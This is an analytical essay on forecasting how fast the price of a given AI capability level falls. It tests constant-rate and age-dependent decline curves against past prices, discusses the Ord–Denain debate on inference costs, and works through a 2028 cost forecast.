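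Using an old level's rate for a new one is also a mistake. At 4.7x a year, a new level's price would fall only 104-fold in three years, so the forecast would be about seven times the curve's price.

### How forecasts would have done in the past

We can use the old MMLU series to test how well a level's past rate predicts its later price. In Epoch AI's data, the price of GPT-3 level performance fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.20 in December 2023, or about 17x a year. At that rate, it would have reached $0.019 by 3 October 2024, but the actual price was $0.07, nearly four times as high.

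For GPT-4 level performance, the same method instead gives a forecast that is too high. The price fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $15 that November, or about 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would have reached roughly $2.60 by 5 February 2025. The actual price was $0.18, a fourteenth of the forecast, although the forecast would have been close a day earlier, before Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rule such as "assume half the recent rate" would have improved the GPT-3 level forecast but made the GPT-4 level forecast worse.

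The table adds two longer tests, which start from the last prices in the old series and end with the DeepInfra prices of late October 2026. It also shows the end prices that a constant decline of 13x a year and the curve would each have given from the same starting prices.

| Level and period | Level's own past rate | Constant 13x | Curve | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Dec 2023 to Oct 2024 | $0.019 | $0.023 | $0.071 | $0.07 |
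| GPT-4, Nov 2023 to Feb 2025 | $2.60 | $0.60 | $0.87 | $0.18 |
| GPT-3, Oct 2024 to Oct 2026 | $0.0005 | $0.0003 | $0.019 | $0.020 |
| GPT-3.5, Oct 2024 to Oct 2026 | $0.0001 | $0.0003 | $0.008 | $0.022 |

The curve comes closest in three of the four cases, and the constant 13x does slightly better for GPT-4 level. The largest errors come from applying an average rate to an old level. A forecaster who did this for GPT-3.5 level in October 2024 would have expected a price almost 200 times lower than DeepInfra charged two years later. Even if Ling-2.6-flash reaches GPT-3.5 level at $0.015, the forecast is still too low by a factor of about 130.

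Nobody could have drawn this curve in 2023 or 2024, because Roodman estimated the two rates from data for 2023 to 2026. The tests also share models and cover only three levels. The tests support using age as a guide, but they aren't strong evidence for this particular curve. It was too optimistic by nearly a factor of three for GPT-3.5 level and too pessimistic by almost a factor of five for GPT-4 level.

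Extending a recent trend can also fail for the market as a whole. Zhu's index of token prices at constant capability fell by 55% between January and December 2025. Seven more months at that pace would have lowered it by about another 40% by July 2026. Instead it rose by about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The largest drops in 2025 came in months when new models entered the index, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February and GPT-5 nano in September. Models on sale both before and after those drops contributed almost nothing to them. A forecast for the next few months therefore depends largely on whether someone will release a cheap model in that time.

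### Which forecasts depend on age

Age matters most for forecasts of when an existing ability will become nearly free. The table shows how long the price of a newly reached capability level takes to fall by a given factor. The last column follows the curve until the level is five years old, then assumes the price falls by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Total fall | Constant 13x | Curve, then hardware |
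|---|---|---|
| 10x | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100x | 22 months | 19 months |
| 1,000x | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10,000x | 3.6 years | 9.3 years |

A task that costs $10 when a model can first do it would cost 10 cents after 19 months on the curve, or after 22 months if the price fell by a constant 13x a year. The two projections differ much more on when the task would cost a tenth of a cent. That difference matters for uses that are worthwhile only at very high volume, such as running a model on every message a large company receives.

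The slowing of price declines as capability levels age does not affect the price of the best model on sale, because developers keep reaching new levels, and the price of each new level starts its own fast decline. The price of the best model depends mainly on how much computation developers choose to use for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best models rose 3x to 18x a year.

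A customer who stays a fixed time behind the best model gets a discount set by the curve, but its bill rises or falls with the starting costs. Suppose a company always buys the capability that was the best a year earlier. On the curve, it pays about a twenty-ninth of what that capability cost when new. If the starting cost of the best model triples every year, the company's bill also triples every year, even though each level it buys has become much cheaper.

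All of this assumes that future levels will get cheaper as fast as recent ones did. If the slowdown comes from changes in the market rather than from age, the prices of levels that models first reach in 2027 may never fall that fast, and even forecasts for new levels would be too optimistic.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of new capabilities

In late 2025 and early 2026 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagreed about whether the cost of running models is a lasting burden on AI progress. Ord's argument starts from reinforcement learning, a form of training that reinforces a model's successful answers to practice problems. According to Denain's summary for Epoch AI, Ord holds that this training helps mainly by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone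 has to pay for each longer output.

Ord also thinks that developers can't easily avoid this cost by training more. His evidence is a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. About 100 times more computation per answer raised the score from around 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so on the same trend, matching the first would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

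Denain doubts that the chart can support such a precise figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis, there are few data points, and better training methods can change the slope. He cites a much smaller-scale study in which one method had more than twice the slope of another. This part of the dispute is about how expensive a new level is when it arrives, so the rate at which levels get cheaper with age doesn't help settle it.

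In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for the burden in data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of working at a given time horizon by its length to get a cost per hour of human work replaced.

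At their cheapest, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks neared the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

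Ord concludes that practical use of AI agents will lag further and further behind METR's trend, because people will have to wait for each new ability to become affordable. He calls the evidence moderate. The comparison covers few models, and METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices, so the true costs could be several times lower.

Denain's main objection is that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available at its release, so the comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. He estimates that its price falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found from benchmark costs. In his example, an AI can at first copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At 10x a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

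| Years after the first success | 5x a year | 10x a year | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,700 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $500 | $230 |
| 3 | $400 | $50 | $68 |
| 5 | $16 | $0.50 | $22 |

If the curve is right, the cost falls faster in the first two years than even Denain's higher rate, so his case for that period is stronger than he presents it. By the fifth year, however, the cost on the curve is higher than in either of his projections. Denain acknowledges that the fall may slow.

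The length of Ord's lag depends on how far a new ability's starting price is above an affordable one. Suppose companies would use o3 at its full horizon once the cost fell from $350 an hour to $12, a tenth of the human rate. That 29-fold fall would take one year on the curve and about 16 months at a constant 13x. A lag this short would be more of a delay than a lasting burden. An ability that starts at 10,000 times an affordable price would take more than nine years on the curve to become affordable.

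If starting costs keep rising relative to what customers will pay, age-dependent rates make the wait for an affordable price grow faster. If prices fall at a constant 13x a year, each tripling of the starting cost adds about five months to the wait. On the age-dependent curve, a rise from 3 to 9 times the affordable price adds about four months, but a rise from 243 to 729 times adds 11, because by then the level is old and its price is falling slowly.

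Denain is therefore right that the cost of a particular ability is usually temporary, as long as it doesn't start out hundreds of times too high. His reply is less reassuring for anyone who always needs the best model, since they pay the starting price of each new level. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed to an OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the existing one. He contrasted this with Coca-Cola, which is the same drink for rich and poor, and expected access to the best AI to become less equal. Falling prices for older levels narrow that gap only for people who are willing to wait.

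Whether a starting price is a burden also depends on what a human would charge for the same work, a point Denain credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A job that costs $50,000 with AI is cheap from the first day if a human would charge $200,000.

### Making a forecast

CatalystNeuro described a project in which a model could read about ten thousand papers for a little over $100 in August 2026. As a worked example, what will the same work cost in August 2028?

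The starting figure should be the cost of the whole job, including reasoning tokens and repeated attempts, as it is here. Token prices can mislead, since Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price often cost more to use. A forecaster who expects to switch models can get a better starting figure by running a small sample of the real work on each candidate than by using the price list.

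Next comes the age of the level, counted from the first model that could do the work, whatever it cost. The model in this project had a capability that was at the frontier in the spring, so the level was about two quarters old in August. By August 2028 it will be ten quarters old. The curve gives a log fall of

8.39 × (e^(−0.129×2) − e^(−0.129×10)) ≈ 4.17,

which is a factor of about 65. The job would cost roughly $1.50.

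A range around that figure should start with a case in which only hardware improves. If it improves 1.4x a year, the cost halves in two years, to about $51. The cost will fall at least that much as long as chip rents don't rise. This is the most useful bound for an old level of capability, because little else may be left to reduce the price.

The curve's past errors can set the other end of the range. The cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, while the curve gives a drop of about 90-fold for a new level over that time. Another error of that size, a factor of eight, would put the cost of the job at about 19 cents.

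| Case | Average annual factor | Cost in August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4x | $51 |
| Curve | 8x | $1.50 |
| Eight times cheaper than the curve | 23x | $0.19 |
| Recent pace continues | 100x | $0.01 |

The last row extends the pace that CatalystNeuro measured in 2026, a 100-fold drop in about a year. Converting the results to token prices shows why this is a poor forecast. If each paper takes 10,000 tokens, the job uses 100 million tokens, and a total of one cent works out to $0.0001 per million. That is 1/150 of the price of Ling-2.6-flash, the cheapest paid model in the 2026 listings.

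The curve's forecast of $1.50 works out to 1.5 cents per million tokens, the same as Ling-2.6-flash costs now. For that forecast to come true, a model as cheap as today's cheapest would have to do work that needed one of the best models in early 2026. The 19-cent case works out to about 0.2 cents per million tokens, less than it costs to run a 3-billion-parameter model on a current chip at the chip's full rated speed. Reaching that price would take better chips and a very small model, so this case belongs at the edge of the range.
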